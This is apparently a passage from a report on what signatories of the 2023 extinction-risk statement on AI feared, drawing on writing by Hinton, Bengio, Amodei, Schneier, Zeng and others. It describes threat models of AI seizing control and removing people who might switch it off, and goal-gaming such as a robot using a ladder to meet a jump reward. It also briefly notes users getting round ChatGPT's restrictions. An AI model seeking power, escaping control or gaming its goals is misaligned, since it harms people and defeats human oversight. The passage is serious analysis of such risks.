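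Hinton cared about other harms but kept them separate from the risk of an AI takeover. He wanted a ten-year prison sentence for anyone who made a video with AI and didn't label it, modelled on counterfeiting laws. But when the PBS interviewer raised fake news, Hinton replied that it was "not the main thing I'm talking about". He thought governments would cooperate more easily against an AI takeover than against fakes, because some politicians benefit from fakes and nobody benefits from losing control to a machine. He compared this to the Cold War, when enemies could work together to avoid a global nuclear war. The statement's comparison with nuclear war fits this reasoning, though Hinton made the remark three weeks before the statement's release.

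### Bengio's argument, step by step

Bengio wrote his case out formally, as a series of definitions, hypotheses and claims. In May 2023 Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defined a potentially rogue AI as one that acts autonomously and might do catastrophic harm to much of humanity, possibly endangering the whole species. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Brains are biological machines, so it is possible to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
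2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could also copy itself, pool the experience of its copies and read the whole internet.
3. Researchers already know how to train AI to pursue goals. If they combine this with superhuman learning, they can build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals by itself.
4. If those goals do not guarantee that it will respect human needs, such an AI could do catastrophic harm, for example because people compete with it for resources or get in its way.
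5. Nobody knows how to give an AI goals that come with this guarantee. So once the principles of superintelligence are known, somebody could build a rogue AI.

The conclusion is only that somebody could build such an AI. To argue that somebody might do so, Bengio described two routes. In the faster one, a genocidal person with the method and enough computing power deliberately builds a superintelligent AI and tells it to destroy humanity. He thought this worse than the spread of nuclear weapons, because a bomb takes huge capital and expertise to build and destroys only a city or region.

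An AI could also cause harm without anyone intending it. Someone might ask it to fix climate change, and it might design a virus that decimates the population, because people are the main obstacle and the instructions didn't define harm clearly enough. Bengio compared this to how companies behave. Society wants useful goods from them but gives them a simpler goal, to maximise profit within the law. They then look for loopholes or lobby to change the law. An AI with a slightly wrong goal might do the same, but it would be more intelligent than any company and have no employees to object. Krueger later gave a very similar account of why he had worried about superintelligence.

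The weakest part of the argument is probably the step from a hostile AI to a catastrophe, because people might have equally capable AI systems to defend them. Bengio addressed this objection in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June. He agreed that safe AI could help to detect pathogens or strengthen computer security, but pointed out that somebody would first have to work out how to make AI safe. He was most concerned that one group would find an improvement that put its system far ahead of all the others, leaving nothing comparable to oppose it. He accepted that society would have a chance to adapt if intelligence grew slowly enough. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on how sudden the progress is, which nobody knew in 2023.

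Bengio also invited experts to break the risk into four probabilities:

- P<sub>A</sub> is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- P<sub>B</sub> is the chance that, if so, somebody will deliberately order it to do something catastrophic.
- P<sub>C</sub> is the chance that, if so, somebody will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
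- P<sub>D</sub> is the chance that existing defences will protect us anyway.

The overall risk is then approximately

P<sub>A</sub> × (1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>C</sub>)) × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>).

The middle part is the chance of the deliberate order, the mistake, or both. With invented figures of 50% for P<sub>A</sub>, 60% for P<sub>B</sub>, 50% for P<sub>C</sub> and 80% for P<sub>D</sub>, the middle part is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, and the total is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 8%.

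Bengio added that if a thousand times fewer people had access to such an AI, the risk would fall by almost as much. In the invented example, if everyone with access is equally likely to cause a disaster, independently of the others, the 80% drops to about 0.16% and the total drops from 8% to about 0.016%, a reduction of roughly 500 times. This helps explain why he wanted to restrict access to superhuman AI until developers could show that it was safe.

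The formula multiplies every other term by P<sub>A</sub>, so the risk is zero if nobody can build a superhuman AI. Even in Bengio's misuse scenario, a user who wants to commit genocide needs a kind of system that did not exist in 2023. In Hendrycks's scenario, a terrorist who uses AI to design a bioweapon might need a much less capable system. Both scenarios involve misuse, so a survey that asked signatories only whether they feared misuse would not distinguish between them.

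Bengio wrote that dangerous AI systems that could escape human control "do not currently exist", and that language models had little or no agency. He still used existing systems as evidence about later ones. Users had taken only months to get round ChatGPT's restrictions on violent and racist speech, which did not make him hopeful about controlling stronger models. Auto-GPT, a program that makes a language model pursue goals by itself, showed how easily somebody could turn a passive system into an active one. On 12 June, Business Insider's *One of the 'godfathers' of AI* (2023) reported in its headline his view that existing systems did not pose an existential risk but that things could get "catastrophic".

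Bengio thought an AI could be a major threat without being completely general, so the system he feared was not quite AGI as people usually define it. He called an AI superhuman if it outperformed people on "a vast array of tasks". An AI that had mastered language but not robotics might manipulate or pay people to act for it, and criminals might do this without realising that their employer was an AI. He counted severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic, as well as extinction.

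ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to shorten his forecast for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. He gave the new range as a 95% confidence interval, which is surprisingly narrow because it leaves at most a 5% chance that superhuman AI would take longer than 20 years. Yet in the same answer he allowed that it might take "many more decades", so the interval is probably best read as a rough impression.

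Not everyone who shortened their forecasts signed the statement. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told the Senate in July that he, Hinton and Yann LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad competence. LeCun still did not sign, so he evidently differed from the other two on more than timing.

### Amodei's three categories

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further than the others and told the Senate which risks he thought the statement was about. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), submitted for the same hearing on 25 July, he sorted the risks of AI by when they would arrive.

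Short-term risks came from systems that existed or soon would, and included bias, privacy, copyright and misinformation. Medium-term risks were two to three years away, when he expected AI might be so much better at science and engineering that people could misuse it to cause large-scale destruction, particularly with biology. Long-term risks would come as AI gained autonomy and became harder to control. At the extreme, a sufficiently powerful AI might threaten all of humanity.

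Amodei mentioned his signature while discussing the long-term risks. He wrote that he, other chief executives and his two fellow witnesses, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed "a statement emphasizing that these risks are a challenge humanity should not neglect", and he linked to CAIS's page. This is very direct evidence that at least one prominent signatory understood the statement as a warning about future autonomous AI. But he wrote the testimony two months after signing, for senators whose attention he wanted to direct to other risks, and its categories may be tidier than his thinking was in May.

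Amodei wanted the senators to concentrate on the medium term. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quotes him as saying that it presented the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". He cited a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts examined whether language models could help somebody do harm with biology. Some of the necessary steps require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and the study found that existing models could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported Amodei's view that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon, but that there was a substantial risk it would be able to supply all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers put safeguards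 in place.

Amodei based his forecast on extrapolation, and suggested measuring an AI system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply to about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 180 to 8,000 times over three years. Skill at biology doesn't grow in proportion to these inputs, and Amodei didn't claim that it would, but the figures show why he thought it unwise to judge the danger by what Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, could do.

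This middle category fits neither "current AI" nor "AGI". The models of 2023 could not reliably do what Amodei feared, but an AI would only need to be good at biology to do it, not at everything, as with the bioweapon in Hendrycks's email. There is also no clear date when the danger would begin, since existing models could already do part of the job, so it is correct to call the risk either "future" or "near-term".

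Amodei's written warning about "2-3 years" concerned "large-scale destruction" from biological misuse. He connected his signature to the long-term risks, for which he gave no date, so signing a statement that mentions "extinction" does not show that he expected human extinction by 2026. "Long-term" did not necessarily mean many decades, either. He called these risks "abstract and distant", but Bloomberg reported that he also warned the senators that AI was much closer than anticipated to overtaking human intelligence.

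The list of signatures gives only hints of other leading signatories' views. The Center for AI Safety lists Shane Legg as Google DeepMind's "Chief AGI Scientist", so he had certainly thought about general AI, but his title doesn't show when he expected it or how he thought it might cause disaster. Demis Hassabis signed simply as the company's chief executive.

### Where they disagreed

The table compares the explanations. Amodei has two rows because he feared different systems at different times.

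| Signatory | System feared | Expected date | Route to disaster | View of the systems of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Sutskever | Superintelligence, well beyond AGI | AI better than experts in most fields "conceivable" within ten years | Not specified | Risks similar to those of other internet technologies |
| Hinton | AI more intelligent than people | Tentatively 5 to 20 years | AI seeks power as a subgoal and takes control | More knowledge than any person, but weaker reasoning |
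| Bengio | Superhuman AI, not necessarily better than people at everything | 5 to 20 years | Somebody orders it to destroy, or gives it a dangerous goal by mistake | No existential risk; little or no agency |
| Amodei, medium term | AI much better at science and engineering | 2 to 3 years | People misuse it, above all to make biological weapons | Able to fill in some of the steps, unreliably |
| Amodei, long term | Highly autonomous and powerful AI | No date | Loss of control, misuse or catastrophic mistakes | Mostly passive, conversing with users |

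The dates are closer together than the public argument about "long-term" risk suggests, and nobody in the table put the danger safely beyond 2050. But the forecasts differ in strength. Altman and Sutskever called the systems they warned of conceivable within ten years, which could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance. Bengio's interval, taken literally, makes superhuman AI almost certain by 2043. Hinton gave a similar range but hedged it so heavily that it could mean any time from the following year to the next century.

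These signatories differed mostly in whether they emphasized accident or misuse. Hinton talked mainly about AI that acquires its own goals. Bengio thought deliberate destruction was the quickest and simplest route to catastrophe, and that unintended goals were a broader and less well understood one. Amodei expected misuse to be the first danger and loss of control to come later.

Bengio and Hinton disagreed most sharply about whether to slow down. Bengio had signed the pause letter because of what he called an "unexpected acceleration" in AI, according to the BBC, and he wanted international organisations to take over the development of the most powerful systems. Hinton, with almost the same forecast, told PBS that the pause letter was "completely unrealistic". He thought AI would be too useful in medicine and in designing better solar cells for anyone to stop it. Instead, he wanted spending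 split closer to evenly between developing AI and addressing its dangers. He estimated that the split was about 99% to 1%. He admitted to having no plan beyond that, and the New Statesman quotes him as saying, "I decided to shout fire. I don't know what to do about it or ..."

The company heads intended to go on building, but they did not rule out slower progress. OpenAI's founders thought stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Yet they also proposed that developers agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI could improve each year. Amodei wanted the law to require every new model to pass safety tests before release. He wrote that because AI was so hard to control, strict tests might slow progress substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He still defended building the technology, partly because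 he thought adversaries would build it if the United States did not, and partly because the best protection against powerful AI often seemed to require powerful AI.

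## Signatories who meant something broader, nearer or less than extinction

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but two days after its release he wrote in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (1 June 2023), "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought the risk was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, which made it worth taking seriously but "not something to panic over". He had thought the statement meant this, and was surprised by headlines about extinction in the New York Times and on the BBC.

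He traced the mistake to a talk he had given that spring at the RSA Conference, a large computer security industry meeting, about humanity's power outgrowing its systems of governance. In it he had listed the internet, AI, synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and nuclear weapons as technologies that could make the consequences of hacking and bad incentives catastrophic. With that list in mind, he read the CAIS sentence as a comparison that put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", and spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics seemed to him "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction" instead.

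The mistake is easy to make because most people who picture a pandemic or a nuclear war picture survivors. A reader who starts from the end of the sentence, which names those two risks, will probably have a terrible catastrophe in mind, not the death of everyone. Schneier closely resembles the imaginary signatory C, who thought extinction impossible and could sign only by reading the word loosely, except that Schneier hardly noticed the word.

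He also had a different kind of system in mind from Hinton or Bengio. He quoted his 2018 book, *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, where he wrote that most of the risks of driverless cars already existed in internet-connected cars with drivers. He did worry about catastrophes involving AI and robots, because they act physically on the world and are vulnerable to "class breaks", flaws that let an attacker into every system of one type at once, such as all the cars of one model. Hackers could cause such a catastrophe even if the machines had no goals of their own.

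Schneier agreed with the essay *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) that runaway AI was probably some way off and that more urgent risks deserved more weight. He also quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who joked that "quite annoying" machines would appear well before belligerent ones, meaning that people would see new dangers coming. Bengio was much less sure of this, because he feared that one group might suddenly pull far ahead.

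Schneier's book shows that he held much the same view five years earlier, which suggests he wasn't just backing away from a signature that had become embarrassing. He still held it that autumn, when he and Nathan Sanders wrote an essay for the New York Times, which he reposted in October as Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023). They put Hinton and Bengio among the "doomsayers", whose hype about existential risk they called "a misguided bet with our future", and sided with reformers who worried about racist policing and sexist hiring systems. Oddly, they attributed the idea that AI was "a risk on par with nukes" to the doomsayers, although Schneier had endorsed something very like it in June.

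### Niekum's spectrum

Scott Niekum, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, accepted that AI could be catastrophic but gave the statement a wider purpose than CAIS did. He discussed it on NPR the day after its release, and Michigan Public carries an edited version of the interview, *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*.

When the interviewer asked whether unregulated AI would end civilisation, Niekum described someone teaching a robot to jump by rewarding it for every inch it gets off the ground. The robot fetches a ladder and climbs it. It has met its goal, but not in the way the person wanted, and it may have scratched something with the ladder. Niekum then asked listeners to imagine self-driving cars or AI weapons taking instructions just as literally. CAIS called this problem proxy gaming. Even a very simple machine can have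 it, and the harm depends on what the machine controls.

Asked about harms AI had already caused, Niekum said that face recognition worked worse on Black people and had led to false arrests, and that AI had amplified misinformation. "But it's a spectrum," he said, adding that the types and levels of risk would almost certainly increase as systems became more capable. He said that "one of the reasons that we put the statement out" was that research on safety, regulation and reducing harm, "both short-term and long-term", had fallen behind the growth in what AI could do.

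CAIS, in its press release, and Hendrycks, in his thread, treated present harms as important but separate from the danger named in the statement. Niekum placed false arrests and catastrophe on the same scale of risk, and described the statement as partly a call for more work across that whole scale. He had not organised the statement, so his account is evidence of what he thought he was supporting, not of what CAIS intended. He mentioned face recognition in answer to a question about existing harms and did not suggest that it could cause extinction. He described AGI as something that companies were still interested in building.

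The philosopher Huw Price, another signatory, took a similar position that August in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He was replying to commentators, including the editors of *Nature*, who dismissed talk of existential risk because AI was already doing harm. Price saw no reason to choose between short-term and long-term risks, and thought the connections between them mattered too. He named one connection, that good regulation would have to deal with both. Two other signatories have proposed a more direct connection, in which the short-term harms help cause the long-term disaster.

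### How ordinary harms could add up to a collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed the statement while at the University of Edinburgh. More than seven months later, her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguished "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. The paper is good evidence of a position that a signatory can hold, but only weak evidence of what she thought in May 2023, because it came later and she has since revised it.

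A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently damages humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh's main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It removes people because they might switch it off, and it turns whatever it can reach into paperclips. The catastrophe has one cause, and each resource the machine seizes makes it better at seizing the next.

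An accumulative catastrophe has many causes, none of which looks existential by itself. The process runs roughly like this:

1. Different AI systems do limited damage in different places. Deepfakes undermine trust in the news, automation removes jobs, and criminals break into household devices.
2. The damage spreads, because economies, governments and armed forces depend on one another. A government that steps up surveillance, for example, may provoke resistance, which it answers with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.
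3. The harms make one another worse. People who have lost their jobs and no longer trust the news are presumably easier to set against each other.
4. Society gets worse at recovering, so each disruption leaves it less able to cope with the next.
5. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

Kasirzadeh illustrated this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and medical and communication systems begin to fail. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to work together,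 and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen without any AI system becoming capable of killing everyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a severe shock, such as a continent-wide blackout, and a 0.1% chance that a healthy society never recovers from one. The risk of permanent collapse is then 0.01% a year (0.1 × 0.001). If distrust and unemployment raise the chance of no recovery to 5%, the risk becomes 0.5% a year (0.1 × 0.05), or about 9.5% over 20 years. The yearly risk is fifty times as high, even though shocks are no more common.

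On this account, the recommendation algorithms and face-recognition systems of 2023 could contribute to a catastrophe decades before it happened, but they would not be enough to cause it. In Kasirzadeh's story, the world depends on AI agents much more capable than anything available in 2023, and the final cyberattack uses such technology too. Someone who held this view could reasonably answer "both" when asked whether they meant current or future AI.

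The last step of Kasirzadeh's argument is its weak point. She considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replied that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent. Most of the economies that COVID-19 disrupted recovered within a few years. Extinction would require more than a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh's definition of an existential catastrophe includes an unrecoverable decline, so her hypothesis could be true even if humanity never went extinct in the plain sense of the statement.

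She also answered critics who might find the process too complicated to predict. She argued that the complexity is realistic and that regulators could watch for warning signs in each sector, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she did not specify where the critical thresholds lie, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

The idea was circulating among future signatories before CAIS published the statement. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, published in September 2022, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that existing AI could "magnify, complicate, or exacerbate other existential risks" without anybody building an AGI with the wrong goals. For instance, a recommendation algorithm that deepened hostility between two nuclear powers would indirectly endanger people by making nuclear war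 more likely. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, signed the statement eight months later. Public reaction to the statement could not have influenced the paper, but the paper does not show that she signed for this reason.

### Zeng's fear of AI that understands nothing

Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, went further than any of these signatories. He thought that AI could threaten human survival without becoming AGI, and that this was the more urgent danger. He explained why in an article published in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* on 4 June 2023, and also by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023).

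Zeng made the same comparison as Schneier but reached the opposite conclusion. He wrote that pandemics, nuclear war and AI are alike because they are hard to predict, affect all of humanity and can kill on a huge scale, so he took the warning of existential risk literally.

He then separated two dangers. In the long term, superintelligent machines might regard people as ants and compete with them for resources, which is close to what Bengio and Krueger feared. In the short term, contemporary AI was dangerous because it processed information without real understanding and could make mistakes that people would not foresee. It did not know what life and death were, so it would not recognize when one of its operations threatened human survival, and people might not notice in time. It could also inflame hostility and prejudice, or control lethal weapons. Such AI could endanger humanity "even without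 reaching the stage of AGI or superintelligence".

Hinton feared machines that would understand more than people do, while Zeng's short-term fear was of machines that understand nothing. These fears lead to different priorities, because more capable AI would make Hinton's problem worse but might conceivably ease Zeng's if it also had real understanding.

Zeng did not explain how a mistake by a system like ChatGPT would kill everyone. His briefing to the UN Security Council on 18 July, published as the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), suggests that he had war partly in mind. He told the Council that using AI to automate negotiations between countries could be catastrophic, and that people must always make the final decision about nuclear weapons. An AI without understanding might well start a nuclear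 war if somebody put it in charge of such negotiations or of nuclear weapons, though the war would cause extinction only if nobody survived it.

Zeng repeated in the briefing that there was a risk of extinction in both the short and long term. He said people had not yet found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. They had also not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humanity, and he thought doing so might take decades. The United Nations summarised this as a warning about "near-term and long-term AI". That wording changes a remark about when the risk exists into one about kinds of system, although Zeng had written of "short-term AI" in June.

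### Dennett's counterfeit people and Norvig's AGI

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, warned about existing systems two weeks before the statement came out, in an Atlantic essay dated 16 May 2023 (according to De Martin's 2023 mailing-list post, *Dennett, "The Problem With Counterfeit People"*). He was worried about programs that pass for human beings online, which he called counterfeit people. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him as writing that anybody could now make them, and that they were "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".

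Dennett argued that counterfeit people threaten democracy, which depends on the informed consent of the people it governs. In his view, they distract and confuse people and play on their fears, so whoever controls these programs controls the public's attention. Wadler (2023), in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, quotes Dennett's conclusion that the public would end up "acquiescing to our own subjugation". Dennett wanted the law to forbid making counterfeit people or passing them on, and thought it might already be too late.

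In Dennett's essay, the systems of 2023 threaten freedom and civilisation. If people were permanently subjugated, that would count as an existential catastrophe, but they would survive it. Dennett wrote the essay without reference to the CAIS statement, so he may have had other fears when he signed. Still, the dates are close enough that his view had probably not changed much.

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. This view complicates the distinction between future general AI and the systems of the day. They compared the chatbots to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was feeble by later standards but could run any kind of program. The new models, they argued, could likewise handle almost any topic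 and take on tasks that nobody had trained them for. The models still invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that fixing every such flaw, including those that people share, would take a superintelligence.

This is a looser standard than matching people at most or all intellectual tasks. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, rejected the claim within about a week. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) put it in a long line of breathless predictions about AGI. But anyone who accepts Norvig's usage need not choose between AGI and the systems of 2023, because that usage counts some of those systems as AGI. Even if CAIS had written "extinction from AGI", some readers could have taken the phrase to cover ChatGPT.

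Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also doubted that superintelligent abilities would appear suddenly. If researchers test models only on sums with five-digit numbers, small models get them all wrong and larger ones abruptly get most of them right. If the test includes easier sums and gives partial credit, scores improve gradually. They wrote that AGI posed "significant risks" and that people should ask who would benefit and who would suffer, but they did not discuss extinction. Their article therefore does not show what Norvig feared when he signed the statement.

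### Sorting the cases

The Center for AI Safety had listed all of these signatories by 31 May 2023. The table sorts seven of them by the three questions about systems, timing and outcome.

| Signatory | Systems | How soon | Outcome | Discussing the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier | AI and robots that attackers can hack, along with simpler technologies already in use | Security risks already present; runaway AI a way off | As bad as a pandemic or nuclear war, but not extinction | Yes, two days later |
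| Niekum | Everything from face recognition to AGI | Already under way, and growing with capability | From false arrests to catastrophe | Yes, one day later |
| Zeng | Contemporary AI, and later superintelligence | Short term and long term, with the short term more urgent | Extinction | Yes, five days later |
| Dennett | Programs that pass for people | Already under way | Loss of freedom and of civilisation | No, two weeks earlier |
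| Dori-Hacohen | Existing and near-term AI | Already under way | Other existential risks become more likely | No, eight months earlier |
| Kasirzadeh | Many systems, none of which has to be AGI | A gradual build-up, to 2040 in her example | Collapse without recovery | No, more than seven months later |
| Norvig | Chatbots that he already called AGI | Already in use | Unspecified "significant risks" | No, about four months later |

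People who fear existing AI systems may still fear extinction. Zeng thought these systems could cause it, while Dennett thought they could destroy freedom. Schneier expected neither outcome, and he thought runaway AI was further off than Hinton or Bengio did.

For some other signatories, there is too little evidence to fill a row. Two years after signing, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told California legislators that language models would "increasingly exacerbate biosecurity vulnerabilities" (Esvelt, 2025). He and Hendrycks also signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit. Its signatories warned of an engineered germ "as damaging as the COVID-19 pandemic or potentially much worse" (NTI, 2025). This fits the bioweapon in Hendrycks's 2023 email, but it would be a guess to call it Esvelt's reason for signing in 2023. Bill McKibben's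 comparison with ignored climate warnings doesn't answer any of the three questions. For Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award in 2007, a later copy of the Center for AI Safety's list has only his name, prize and post, none of which shows what he feared.

Schneier's post shows that at least one signatory did not believe AI could cause extinction. Zeng's article shows that at least one signatory who feared extinction did not have only AGI or superintelligence in mind. Neither shows how common these views were. The seven people in the table are about 2% of the more than 350 who had signed by the first day, and the share who agreed with at least one of them could be only a little higher than that, or it could be a majority.

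The seven are not a random sample either. Journalists chose to interview Niekum, along with Andrew Barto and Phillip Isola, two other AI researchers who signed. Kasirzadeh and Dori-Hacohen study the links between present and existential risks, so they had professional reasons to write about them. Schneier wrote his post because the headlines had surprised him, and signatories who feared exactly what the headlines described had no such reason to write.

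## What interviews and surveys of AI experts show

Nobody seems to have published a survey of the statement's signatories. The nearest substitute is a set of interviews with people who had signed the pause letter, at least six of whom also signed the statement. Surveys of AI researchers in general are much larger and at least show how common it was in the field to take the risk of extinction seriously.

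### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students, studied the pause letter's early supporters for a course in spring 2023 and reported their findings in *Why They're Worried*. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%. They interviewed 21 people, and the others answered written questions.

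Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause, and some did not like the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory admitted to not reading all of it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, said that "you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this", but that on average he shared its sentiment.

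The signatories interviewed had signed mainly to draw attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought a thousand signatures would not make a difference but regulators would. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner believed the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious, and Baeza-Yates expected its best-known signatories to influence the public. All the participants agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, but for very different reasons.

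According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" described in parts of the letter. Will Knight of Wired reported this finding, and MIT News quotes him as writing that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity".

This finding is less certain than it sounds. Struckman and Kupiec did not give a count, and they did not ask how likely extinction was in either questionnaire, so they seem to have judged from what people chose to talk about. Vardi told them that "Doomsday is not upon us", but added that he was not saying whether it was coming, so he may still have thought AI could cause extinction later.

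The participants mostly discussed problems that were already happening. They worried about misinformation, scam emails, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, and the badly paid workers in countries such as Kenya who filter disturbing material for technology companies. Most brought up lost jobs. Several thought AI was giving a few companies too much power, and Winfield objected to the energy it used.

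According to Struckman and Kupiec, nearly all these worries arose because nobody understood how the models worked. They cited Stuart Russell, who had asked a researcher whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own and was told, "We have no idea." Someone who finds that answer frightening is worried about what an existing system might be doing unnoticed, rather than about any harm it has visibly done.

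Some participants had concerns that went well beyond present harms. Rosman feared everything from scams to the use of AI to make poisons that could kill large numbers of people, and he thought humanity might "only have one shot at getting something right". James Koppel, a specialist in software quality, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

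Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias", noted that their sample lacked people who disagreed with the letter, and said they did not hold their own opinions tightly. The paper had not been peer-reviewed. One interviewee, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed the letter. But all the interviewees read and approved how the paper represented them, so the quotations are probably fair.

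### How far the interviews apply to the statement

The pause letter covered propaganda, lost jobs and much else, so people could agree with much of it while doubting that AI could end civilisation. The statement covers only the risk of extinction, which left such doubters little to support. This suggests that they were rarer among its signatories than among the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed. At least one signatory, Schneier, did not believe that AI could cause extinction.

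The wish to draw attention probably carries over better to the statement. Someone who signed a letter they largely disagreed with because it might make regulators listen could have signed the statement for the same reason. The statement would also have been easier to sign, because it did not ask for a pause they thought unrealistic.

Most of the interviews took place between 20 April and 8 May 2023, at least three weeks before CAIS published the statement, so those participants were not explaining a decision to sign it. Opinions were also changing quickly that spring, as Hinton's had. The interviews are a poor guide to why company staff signed the statement, because few early signatories of the pause letter worked at the leading AI laboratories, whereas dozens of the statement's signatories did.

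### The participants who signed both

The interviews record what at least the people who signed both texts feared around the time of the statement. The best known of them is Andrew Barto, a professor emeritus at the University of Massachusetts who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by rewarding it for good results. The Center for AI Safety named him among its notable signatories on the day the statement was released. He spoke to Struckman on 27 April, about a month earlier.

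Barto was worried about badly specified goals. He said that you "ask for something, but not what you should have asked for", and the system finds the best way to satisfy the request as given. Nobody knows beforehand what that way will be. Niekum's robot with the ladder illustrates the same problem.

Barto also thought companies were releasing AI without proper testing. He said a civil engineer with a new idea for a bridge would not just build it and let the public try it. In the early days of reinforcement learning, he had enjoyed seeing systems do unexpected things, but those systems had stayed in the laboratory. He feared propagandists would use AI to manipulate politics, and he wondered how a chatbot could retract a false claim as a respectable journalist would.

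Propaganda and hasty releases were problems with the systems of 2023. The badly specified goal is harder to classify, because it can cause trouble in a toy robot and, according to Bengio, catastrophe in a superintelligence. Struckman and Kupiec do not quote Barto on extinction, or on how capable a system must be for its mistakes to be catastrophic. His interview is good evidence that he was worried about existing AI, but it doesn't show that this was his only worry.

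Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT and had spent a year as a visiting researcher at OpenAI, spoke to Struckman on 8 May. He was "most worried about the weaponization of this technology". He thought it almost certain that many countries would adapt "these models" for war, and that the advantage of having the most powerful AI would create an arms race. He had always supported open-source software, but he was now uncomfortable even thinking about whether such models should be open.

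Isola feared misuse, and he seems to have had in mind models like those of 2023 or their close successors. A war fought with them could kill enormous numbers of people without causing extinction. According to Struckman and Kupiec, he, Vardi and an anonymous participant all raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Three weeks later, CAIS published a sentence that compared AI to nuclear war and pandemics. That comparison would probably have appealed to Isola, whatever he thought of the word "extinction".

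Four more participants appear on a 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's list, which does not show when each person signed. They are Rosman, Vardi, the roboticist Alessandro Saffiotti and the philosopher Steve Petersen. Of the four, only Petersen researches the risk from superintelligence. Saffiotti thought it extremely dangerous that people were building systems too complex to understand or control, and might still use them in ways that affected human lives and the planet.

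Vardi's signature is the most surprising. In April he had wanted people to deal with "the clear and present danger", not with doomsday, yet at some point he signed the statement about extinction. He may have changed his mind, or he could have treated the statement as he had treated the pause letter. He rejected nearly all of that letter but signed it because he valued it as a public declaration by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

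### A survey of 2,778 AI researchers

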